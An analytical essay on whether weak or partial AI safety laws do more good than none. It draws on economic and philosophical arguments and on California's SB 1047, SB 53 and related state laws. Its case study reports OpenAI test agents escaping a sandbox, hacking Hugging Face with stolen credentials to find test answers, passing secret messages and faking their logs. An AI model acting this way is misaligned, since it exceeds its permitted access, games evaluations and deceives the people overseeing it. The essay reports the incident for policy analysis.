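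A waiting period slows development by less than its length, because the company can keep working with its older model. Suppose the older model would need six months to help build the next one, and a newer model works twice as fast. With no waiting period, the next model is ready in three months. With a 90-day wait, the older model does half the work in the first three months and the newer one finishes the rest in six weeks, so the three-month wait costs the company only six weeks. In general, a wait of w delays the next model by

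w × (1 − 1/s)

where s is how many times faster the newer model works. On the same assumption, Anthropic's 14 days would cost it one week. A twofold gain from one model to the next is probably too high for now. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that AI help had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving, but that compares using AI with not using it.

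The wait slows development much more if a new model is dramatically better than its predecessor. If it works ten times as fast, a 90-day wait stretches the time to the next model from 18 days to 99. But the rule doesn't set a maximum pace. A model that has completed its wait and can build a successor in a month could help build three in a row before the first of them completed its own.

That supports part of what Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch. Common Dreams quotes him complaining that the waiting periods are too short and would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. Readers of an AI Futures Project post on pacing had discussed a stricter rule, under which only systems trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. One reader worried that capabilities would build up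 during the wait without feedback from real use, and that nobody could say exactly when training ends. Amodei's rule has the same two problems, though its shorter wait makes the first one milder.

Yoon overstates his case when he says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, because the second and fifth elements would let an agency block a training run. It is uncertain whether the agency would do so, since Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds and leaves the agency to set them.

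In an essay published the same day, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to that reliance on the agency's judgement. They argued that regulating models one at a time is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They warned that companies might carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the fifth element has a serious gap, because an agency that can't measure safety can't check whether it has kept up with capability. The agency could refuse permission whenever it was unsure, which would turn the speed limit into something close to a pause, or it could approve whatever it couldn't prove dangerous. A legislature can choose between these outcomes by deciding who has to prove what, and the EPA's forty years of trouble with its burden of proof show how much that choice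 matters.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the five elements, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he repeatedly asks how a law would make them enforceable. He says Anthropic writes one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it actually uses, so a reluctant company could presumably do worse. He also reports that evaluators inside the leading companies don't yet have the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company can withdraw voluntary access just when it becomes important, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Amodei's law would give AI evaluators such a right, so even a version with weak thresholds would add something that voluntary access lacks.

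Amodei gives three reasons for stopping short of a pause or a ban. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a good argument against a pause that only one side observes, but a weaker one against an agreement. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, imagines two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush anyway, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you are probably better off holding back. Each country does best by matching the other, which makes an agreement easier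 to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Carlsmith admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. If not, Amodei is relying on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. The benefits can justify some risk, but hardly a large risk of extinction that a few more years of work could remove. His position then depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without defending it, and Miotti rejects it. Extra time and better testing help people find a way to make superintelligence safe if one exists, but otherwise they only delay extinction.

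### Indifference and opposition

Suppose Miotti is completely right, and a weak law does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Then someone who cares only about extinction has no reason to campaign for the law, but so far has no reason to campaign against it either. Most people also care about lesser disasters, and should still want a law that prevents some of them.

Few people can be certain of the all-or-nothing view, and any doubt gives a weak law some expected value. Suppose a campaigner gives the view a probability of 0.8. If the view is false, the law would cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 5, or 1 point. The campaigner would prefer a ban that would cut the risk by 40 points. Opposing the weak law makes sense if passing it lowers the chance of the ban by more than 2.5 percentage points, since 0.025 × 40 is also 1. Otherwise, the campaigner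 needs evidence that the law does direct harm to justify opposing it.

| Probability of the all-or-nothing view | Expected gain from the law (points of risk) | Fall in the chance of a ban that cancels the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Greater confidence that the law would reduce no risk makes opposition easier to justify, because there is less to lose by defeating it. The assumed benefit of 5 points is also generous. The illustrative law that cut a 2% yearly hazard by a tenth for three years reduced risk by only 0.58 points. With that figure and a 0.8 probability that the law does nothing, opposition would be justified if the law lowered the chance of a ban by about 0.3 points. Hagmann and colleagues found much larger shifts in support for a carbon tax, although they measured opinions and not laws.

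Like any stronger law, though, the ban can't lose more than the chance it already had of passing. If the Sanders–Casar Act has a 1% chance of becoming law before January 2029, the loss is at most 0.4 points, less than the campaigner's expected gain of 1. The campaigner therefore has to argue that the weak law would obstruct a later ban. A federal law that overrides state laws might do that, but it is hard to believe that a duty to report incidents would, because the reports could give campaigners for a ban some of their best evidence.

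Some people who want a ban reason roughly this way. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants a strong international agreement against superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. He thinks weak rules can't do much about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but that they can have small effects and may be easier to pass in the meantime. Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. He also warns that badly designed restraint might concentrate power in a few hands, give up ground to authoritarian governments, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

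### Whether safety can make a catastrophe worse

Cappelen and colleagues offer a more surprising argument that AI safety measures may do direct harm. Their paper, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up might kill her, so it is kinder to refuse. They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk.

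The argument has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point, with a suggested threshold of any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that with safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails. The fourth is that people shouldn't do something they expect to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer.

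Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe, and they ask readers which premise to give up. They don't extend the reasoning to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead surgeons to use ever more dangerous scalpels.

The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. An optimist can reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because of bottlenecks and partly because near-perfect safety needs precision, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. They also doubt that people can rely on powerful AI to protect them from other powerful AI. Even if the two sides are evenly matched on average, a single period when the protective systems fell behind could be enough for disaster, and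 the later it came, the worse it would be.

These are good reasons to doubt that risk will ever reach zero, but they don't make a failure certain within any period that matters. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 2% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is about 4%. If it instead levels off at one in a thousand, a failure is certain eventually, but the average wait is at least several hundred years. Many generations would live safely in that time, and a lot could change. A ban would also undermine the premise that the risk continues indefinitely, since stopping and reversing development could prevent a failure altogether.

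The premise is that failures get worse on average as AI becomes more powerful, so it allows for exceptions, such as those that might arise if people build better defences as AI improves. One reply is that some laws reduce the damage from a failure at any level of AI power, for example by paying for vaccine stockpiles or making companies rehearse a shutdown. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this kind of measure challenges the premise. They also note that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough for a failure to be fatal. After that point, delaying the failure no longer makes it worse and gives people more time alive. The argument therefore applies only if people would survive the first failure without the safety measure and might not survive it with the measure.

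Whether a safety measure raises the height of the fall depends on the measure. Guardrails that make a model acceptable to customers may well help its developer earn the money to build a stronger one. A speed limit on development lowers the height if the chance of failure depends on how much time passes. Suppose the climber has a 10% chance of slipping in each hour, so that she falls after ten hours on average. At 10 feet an hour she falls from about 100 feet, and at 5 feet an hour from about 50. If her chance of slipping depends only on the number of holds she reaches for, climbing slowly doesn't change the height.

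People may also learn from early failures, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss the hope that they would learn more from a more serious first failure. The breach of Hugging Face suggests that people can learn from a failure that causes nowhere near 10,000 deaths. It led OpenAI to pause some of its training and gave sponsors of several bills their main example. A law on incident reports spreads such lessons without delaying failures until AI is more powerful, so the argument gives no reason to vote against it.

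The final premise is the hardest to reject if "worse" covers everything that matters. But legislators who accepted the argument would allow a preventable disaster, in which thousands of people might die, because they were confident it would spare more people later. They would need far better evidence for the other three premises than anyone has.

The argument does fit one kind of weak law, a certification scheme that reassures customers without making the product much safer. Westover and Sheffield fear this kind of stamp of approval. Suppose certification cuts the chance of a disaster from each use of a model by 20% but leads people to use the model 50% more, including in hospitals and power stations. The expected number of disasters rises by a fifth, because 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2. With that much extra use, certification would have to cut the danger of each use by more than a third to reduce the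 expected number of disasters.

A certificate probably wouldn't cause a 50% rise, since companies and governments have adopted AI very quickly without one. Legislators can also limit the certificate's value. Amodei wants compliance with an AI law to give a company no protection when it carelessly causes harm, so its lawyers and insurers would still have to ask whether the model was safe.

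## Whether a step towards the best is always an improvement

Supporters often call a modest bill a step in the right direction. The phrase rests on the assumption that the more a law resembles the ideal law, the better it will work. One counterexample is the certification scheme that made AI more dangerous by encouraging people to use it, since an ideal law might well include certificates. Philosophers and economists have found more general reasons to doubt the assumption.

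### Ranking two bills without knowing the best one

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that knowing the ideal is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between real options. Learning that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Sen was criticising philosophers such as John Rawls, who focused on describing perfectly just institutions. He goes further than Demsetz did in attacking the nirvana approach, since he holds that even a correct description of the ideal would not be enough to rank real arrangements.

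Ranking options by how close they come to the ideal is difficult because they differ in several ways at once, and somebody has to decide which differences matter most. An option closer to the ideal can also be worse than one further away. Sen points out that a person who prefers red wine to white may like either of them better than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

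A law can also have more of the ideal law's features and do less good. Suppose a legislator's ideal AI law would license frontier developers, require outside audits and create an agency to enforce both. A bill with licences and audits but no agency has two of the three features. It might do less good than a bill that only created the agency, because nobody would check the licences or read the audits.

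Sen also doubts that reasonable people would agree on the ideal. He imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Only Anne can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a good claim, and Sen thinks there may be no impartial way to choose among them. Yet people who disagree about such principles can often agree on a particular change. Ending apartheid reduced injustice without making South Africa perfectly just. Similarly, a legislator who wants a ban on superintelligence, one who wants licensing and one who would rely mostly on the courts might all vote to protect employees who report dangers.

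Sen says that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. A review in La Vie des idées objects that everyone knows how to measure a mountain, whereas choosing the measure is part of the problem of justice. The criticism is fair and applies to AI laws too. A legislator can't rank two bills until she has some idea of how much a lower risk of catastrophe is worth in money or delayed medical research. But she can form a view on that without designing the perfect law. If the bills are close and her values favour different ones, she may not be able to rank them at all, and Sen accepts that careful argument leaves some conflicts unresolved.

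Sen's argument implies that a legislator doesn't have to know what the best AI law would be before voting for a bill that improves on having none. But she also can't argue for one by pointing to its resemblance to a better law, because that resemblance is no evidence that the bill will do any good.

### The theorem of the second best

Economists have a formal result about the same mistake, called the theorem of the second best. Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Real markets never meet all of those conditions. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents an economy from meeting one condition of the best outcome, meeting the others is, in general, no longer desirable, even when it is still possible. The natural policy of meeting as many conditions as possible can therefore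 make the outcome worse.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin, who explains the idea with the example of buying a car. A buyer's ideal is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford has two of the ideal car's three features, yet the buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which has none of them.

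*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives the example of an economy with three goods that people value equally. One carries a 10% tax that the government can't remove, and another carries a smaller tax that it can. An ideal economy would have neither tax. Abolishing the second tax would bring the economy closer to that ideal, but if the tax is 9.6% or less, doing so makes people worse off, because they then buy too much of that good and too little of the one still taxed. The best tax on the second good is about 4.6%. If the first tax is 100% instead, the best second tax is about 26%, and abolishing a second tax of up to 61% makes people worse off.

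An AI safety law can backfire in a similar way if it covers only some developers. Suppose covered developers do 100 units of work, each carrying a risk of 1, so the total risk is 100. A new rule halves the risk of each unit to 0.5. But the rule is a burden, and 40 units of work move to developers it doesn't cover, where each unit carries a risk of 2. The total is now

60 × 0.5 + 40 × 2 = 110

Under an ideal law, every unit would carry a risk of 0.5. The rule achieves this for 60 of the 100 units, yet the total risk rises by a tenth.

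If a share m of the work moves, the total is 50 + 150m, which is below 100 only when m is less than one third. More generally, if the rule cuts the risk of each unit from a to b, and the risk elsewhere is c, the rule reduces total risk as long as the share that moves is below

(a − b) / (c − b)

The table applies this formula to covered work that starts with a risk of 1.

| Risk per unit under the rule | Risk per unit at uncovered developers | Share of work that can move before total risk rises |
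|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1 | All of it |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 33% |

If the developers a law doesn't cover are no more dangerous than the covered ones were before it passed, work moving to them can cancel the law's benefit but can't make the law harmful. So someone who opposes a bill because it will drive work elsewhere has to show both that a lot of work will move and that it will be more dangerous where it goes. The added danger is plausible if the work goes to a company with poor security or a country with no interest in safety, but much less plausible if a large developer moves an office from California to Texas and keeps the same staff and procedures.

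It takes less displacement to cancel the benefit of a weak rule than of a strong one, as the last two rows show, but a weak rule should also cause less displacement. Suppose that every 10% cut in the risk of covered work drives away another 8 units, so that halving the risk drives away 40. Cutting the risk by a quarter then drives away 20 units and leaves the total risk at 100, where it started. The best rule cuts the risk of covered work by an eighth, which drives away 10 units and lowers the total to 98.75. The strictest rule would reduce risk most if nobody could leave, but a milder one can be better when some developers are out of the law's reach.

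Legislators can also make it harder to escape the law. If the original rule also applied to half of the 40 units that moved, for example because it covered anyone selling to customers in the state, the total would fall to 80. These numbers are invented, and a legislator would need to estimate the real ones. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a frontier developer very little compared with training a model, so it seems unlikely to drive away a third of the work, though a long halt to development in one country might.

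In 1977 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who know too little to find the second-best option should follow the ideal rules anyway. He assumed that each further departure from the best setting does more harm than the one before, so moving without knowing the right direction does more harm than good on average. Lipsey replied that this is an argument for keeping the current policy, whatever it is. He also rejected the assumption, because the harm can't keep growing. For example, raising a tax on peanuts does no further harm once people have stopped buying them. Without that assumption, he concluded, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including the status quo.

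So the theorem doesn't favour opponents of AI laws, since having no law is another imperfect arrangement. A legislator also doesn't have to understand the whole economy before she votes. Lipsey notes that many practical questions are much narrower, such as how to cut pollution by a given amount at the lowest cost. Robin Boadway's survey *Second-Best Theory* (2017) describes how economists also learned to include side effects in other imperfect markets when they assess public programmes. For an AI bill, the most important side effect may be how much work would move and where.

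Wiens adds that the theorem's warning doesn't apply to every obstacle to the ideal. He models a society that values freedom, equality and security, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and has to give up some of one to get more of another. The ideal has freedom at about 0.67 and the other two at about 0.76. If circumstances limit equality to 0.6, the society should keep freedom where it was and raise security to about 0.96 to make up for the shortfall. The warning applies when an obstacle forces two things out of proportion with each other.

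A shortage of inspectors is probably a harmless kind of obstacle. The state can't inspect as much as it would like, so it relies more on incident reports. A law that binds one company but not its more dangerous rival is worrying, because every extra burden on the first helps the second.

### The nearest hill and the highest one

A legislature rarely stops at one law, so a bill that makes things slightly worse might still be the first step towards something much better. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus examined this hope in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. He pictured a society as a climber in a mountain range, where height stands for justice. The highest peak may be some distance away, and the route to it may lead downhill.

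In a reply to his critics, Gaus (2018) gives an example of a society that has to decide who gets which jobs, how much people earn, how to supply private goods, and how to supply public goods such as roads. It can leave each of these four decisions to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote, which makes 81 possible arrangements. Currently, officials decide on public goods and the market decides the rest. Suppose this arrangement scores 50 for justice, and the ideal, which puts everything except private goods to a vote, scores 100.

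The obvious first step is to let people vote on public goods. But while the market still sets incomes, the rich may dominate the vote, and the score falls to 40. Having officials set incomes instead would raise the score to 60 but lead away from the ideal, because it gives more power to experts and less to voters. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice".

The Choice arises because the parts of an arrangement affect each other. If each decision contributed to justice separately, there would be only one hill, and every improvement would lead towards the top. Gaus borrowed the mathematics from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who modelled how the effect of one gene depends on others. The more parts an arrangement has, and the more they interact, the more certain a society is to face The Choice. Gaus thinks real institutions are like this, and cites Elinor Ostrom, who found in her fieldwork that changing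 a single rule could lead to very different outcomes.

Federal AI law offers a similar choice. Suppose the ideal is a single national standard, with a strong agency to enforce it and no separate state rules. Congress could move towards this by overriding state laws now and creating the agency later, but people would have less protection than they do today until the agency was working. If more states copied California's law instead, safety would probably improve sooner, but the country would move further from a single standard.

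Gaus's scores can show how confident someone should be of reaching 100 before going downhill. Suppose a society at 40 reaches 100 with probability p and otherwise stays at 40. The step down is then worth 40 + 60p on average, which is better than settling for 60 only if p is above one third. The threshold is higher still if the years spent at 40 are counted. Congress passed no binding law on frontier safety in the years when AI was advancing fastest, so a one-in-three chance is a lot to expect from a promise to create the agency later.

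People also know much less about a distant ideal than about small changes to the society they live in. They can reasonably guess the effect of changing one rule because everything around it stays familiar, but they can't do this for a society in which almost every rule is different. Gaus expects that anyone who got near the ideal would drastically revise their idea of it, and might find that they had already passed it. In AI this can happen within months. A legislator who described the perfect safety law in early 2024 might well have built it around training compute. That September, OpenAI released o1, whose performance also improved when it used more compute to answer a question.

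In *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher John Holbo sums up Gaus's advice by saying that a climber should probably go up the mountain she is already on, since she probably can't see the highest one. This is good advice for most AI bills, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that only a worldwide ban would reduce the risk of extinction, because they see no smaller improvement to make. The Choice between improving the law now and moving towards the ideal may also not arise. For example, a law on incident reports can improve safety now and show legislators what a stronger law should contain.

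A legislator can accept Gaus's point about distant peaks and still consider what comes next. The revised FRONTIER Act has already been drafted, so she can form a reasonable view of whether a weaker bill would stop it, but nobody can do that for an ideal system of AI regulation in 2040. When she has one bill to vote on, she should judge what it would do while it lasted and how it would affect other laws that have been drafted. She should give very little weight to the claim that it leads towards or away from a perfect system.

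### When the better rescue costs no more

In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton describes a case in which the best option is easy to see and requires no more sacrifice than the next best. Two children are about to die. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child but lose both her arms, or save both children with the same loss. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because she could save the other with no further sacrifice. Together, these judgments seem to imply that she ought to save neither child rather than only one. Horton finds this implausible, since the best moral view would surely not discourage her from saving a child.

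His solution depends on what she is willing to do. If she isn't willing to give up her arms for anyone, she may walk away. If she is willing to do it for one child, she can't use the loss of her arms as an excuse for leaving the other. She ought to save both, and if she won't, she ought to do the next best thing and save one.

Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, sees two difficulties with this view in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others does more than duty requires, because being willing to make the sacrifice makes it a duty. It also implies, oddly, that someone who was willing to help but did nothing has done wrong, while someone who did nothing and was never willing has not.

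Pummer would instead reject the puzzle's assumption that someone who won't take the best permissible option should take another permissible option rather than a wrong one. This rule sounds right in ordinary cases. For example, a person who isn't going to say something nice should say nothing rather than something nasty. But suppose one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Whoever presses either button will die in agony. It seems wrong to press the first button when the second requires no greater sacrifice. Yet the rule would absurdly require anyone who wasn't going to press the second to let all hundred children die.

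Pummer concludes that the passer-by ought to save both children or neither, but that if she isn't going to save both, she may save one. Daniel Muñoz questions another assumption, that a wrong act is always morally worse than a permissible one. If he is right, saving one child can be wrong and still be better than saving neither. Horton, Pummer and Muñoz disagree about where the reasoning fails, but if a passer-by were willing to save only one child, none of them would tell her to let both die.

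Pummer allows an exception. Suppose the passer-by could give up her arms to save one child's left arm, or make the same sacrifice to save that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm might show so little respect for the second child that doing nothing would be better. This exception is hard to apply to legislation, because a law that prevents some deaths is worth having for the people it saves, even if its sponsors showed disrespect to everyone they left out.

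Horton's problem arises only when the better option requires no extra sacrifice. A legislator who can vote only for one weak bill or for nothing is like a passer-by who can reach only one child, and nobody thinks it wrong to save that child. Even when a stronger bill exists, it usually needs more votes and requires more of companies, so choosing the weaker one may be a reasonable compromise.

A legislator also has less excuse than the passer-by for doing nothing. The passer-by is permitted to walk away because she would lose her arms, but most of the burdens of an AI law fall on other people, and the formula for net gain already includes them. Pummer says that if the rescue required no sacrifice, the passer-by ought to save both children, or save one if she wasn't going to save both. By the same reasoning, a legislator should vote for any bill with a positive net gain when no better one is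 available. She might lose her seat, but voters can reasonably expect her to take that risk.

The problem is a good guide to handling amendments. Suppose a bill protects employees who report dangers at AI companies but leaves out contractors, and one extra line would cover them without losing any votes or adding much expense. A sponsor who refuses to add the line because some protection is better than none is like the passer-by who saves one child and leaves the other. Legislators should press for the amendment. If it fails, they should still vote for the bill, because without the bill the employees would be unprotected too.

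## Four laws as tests of the argument

Since 2024, legislatures have faced the choice between a flawed law and no law often enough to test the argument. California rejected one frontier safety bill and passed a weaker one, which New York and Illinois largely copied. Colorado and the European Union passed laws with known defects and tried to fix them before the main duties took effect. Each case provides evidence on at least one term in the net gain: the harm a law averts (B), what it costs (C), the flexibility it gives up (I) and how much it reduces the chances of a better law (D).

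### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to write a safety plan, submit it to California's attorney general and be able to turn the model off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held the developer liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill also covered companies that spent $10 million or more adapting someone else's large model, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

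Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model but ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he agreed with Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

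The point about smaller models is a weak reason for a veto, because a veto leaves them just as unregulated. A false sense of security does harm only if people would otherwise have demanded something better. The law Newsom signed a year later also applies only to very large models. Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the objection about strict standards that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

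Newsom's request for evidence was a better reason because California could gather that evidence without passing the law, and he set a group of experts to work on it.

### What a year of waiting brought

The group's final report appeared on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It found that evidence of danger had grown since its March draft, with developers reporting sudden gains in model abilities relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also concluded, as Newsom had, that size alone was a poor basis for choosing which models to regulate.

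But the group also thought that outside evaluation was essential. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), the group reasoned that companies do not always volunteer information about their safety practices and testing, and that the evaluators at METR had received only limited access in 2024. California spent a year learning after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and part of what it learned supported that bill's requirement for outside audits. SB 53, the bill that followed the report, does not require them. The economic case for waiting assumes that a legislature will use what it learns, but here the legislature used some of it and left out a part that the industry disliked.

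Despite the compromise, Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year later than an ordinary bill signed in September 2024 would have. No AI catastrophe happened in that year, so the delay probably did little direct harm. That doesn't make the veto a good decision, since nobody in 2024 could have known how the year would go. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the vetoed bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble."

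The larger loss came later, because California still had neither mandatory audits nor a shutdown requirement in the summer of 2026. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Newsom asked for proposals on a kill switch and outside evaluators, both of which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.

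### SB 53 and the laws that copied it

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits, kill switch, Board of Frontier Models and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 requires a company to disclose its intentions but not to prove that it can carry them out.

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the Act's requirements. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year and publish a report before releasing each new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents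 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also protects employees who assess these risks and warn others about them.

Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have no systematic way to check compliance. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* treated the law's modesty as its strength, because the state would get the data it needed while companies remained free to experiment. But it added that the law's value would depend on how California carried it out.

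New York's RAISE Act moved closer to SB 53 before Governor Hochul signed it. The version that Kevin Frazier criticised had fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, which the final law cut to $1 million and $3 million. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, which is stricter than SB 53's 15 days. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer call the differences between the two laws minor but meaningful. Illinois passed SB 315, which added outside audits, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nearly all the evidence about how these laws work comes from California.

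One of the RAISE Act's sponsors compared the act to New York's data security law in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. The data security law requires companies to take reasonable precautions and tell the attorney general about any breach of consumer data, and the state has won lawsuits and settlements under it. The comparison is encouraging, but data security laws make companies report ordinary breaches, while SB 53 covers only a short list of very serious incidents, a difference that mattered a great deal in July 2026.

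### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages from public sites. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to give themselves wider access. They then spread across the company's research computers until they found one that could connect to the internet.

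The agents then apparently worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they broke in with stolen credentials and carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that about 1,200 agents had come across a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

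SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the incident at Hugging Face. The Act covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident caused no deaths or injuries, and no damage on that scale.

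The hack better fits a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED says the Act excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion is for tests designed to bring out the deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

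The public instead learned about the intrusion from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a joint report in late August. OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Mission Local also reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident that SB 53 did not cover either.

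In this case the reporting duty prevented nothing and revealed nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out. The incident reports are exempt from public records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

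Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he may be right about reporting. The vetoed bill would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed that this incident raised that risk.

SB 1047 is less likely to have prevented the attack. Its duty to take reasonable care applied before a company used a model for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was conducting an evaluation. A kill switch is also of little use to a company that doesn't know its models have escaped, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Regular outside audits might have done more. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its agents in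 ways that its own researchers thought important, which the company later admitted, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### Whether anyone has paid a penalty

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His two claims, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, rely on rules older and more general than SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety and endangering them by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. Press reports of the suit mention no SB 53 penalty against OpenAI or any other company.

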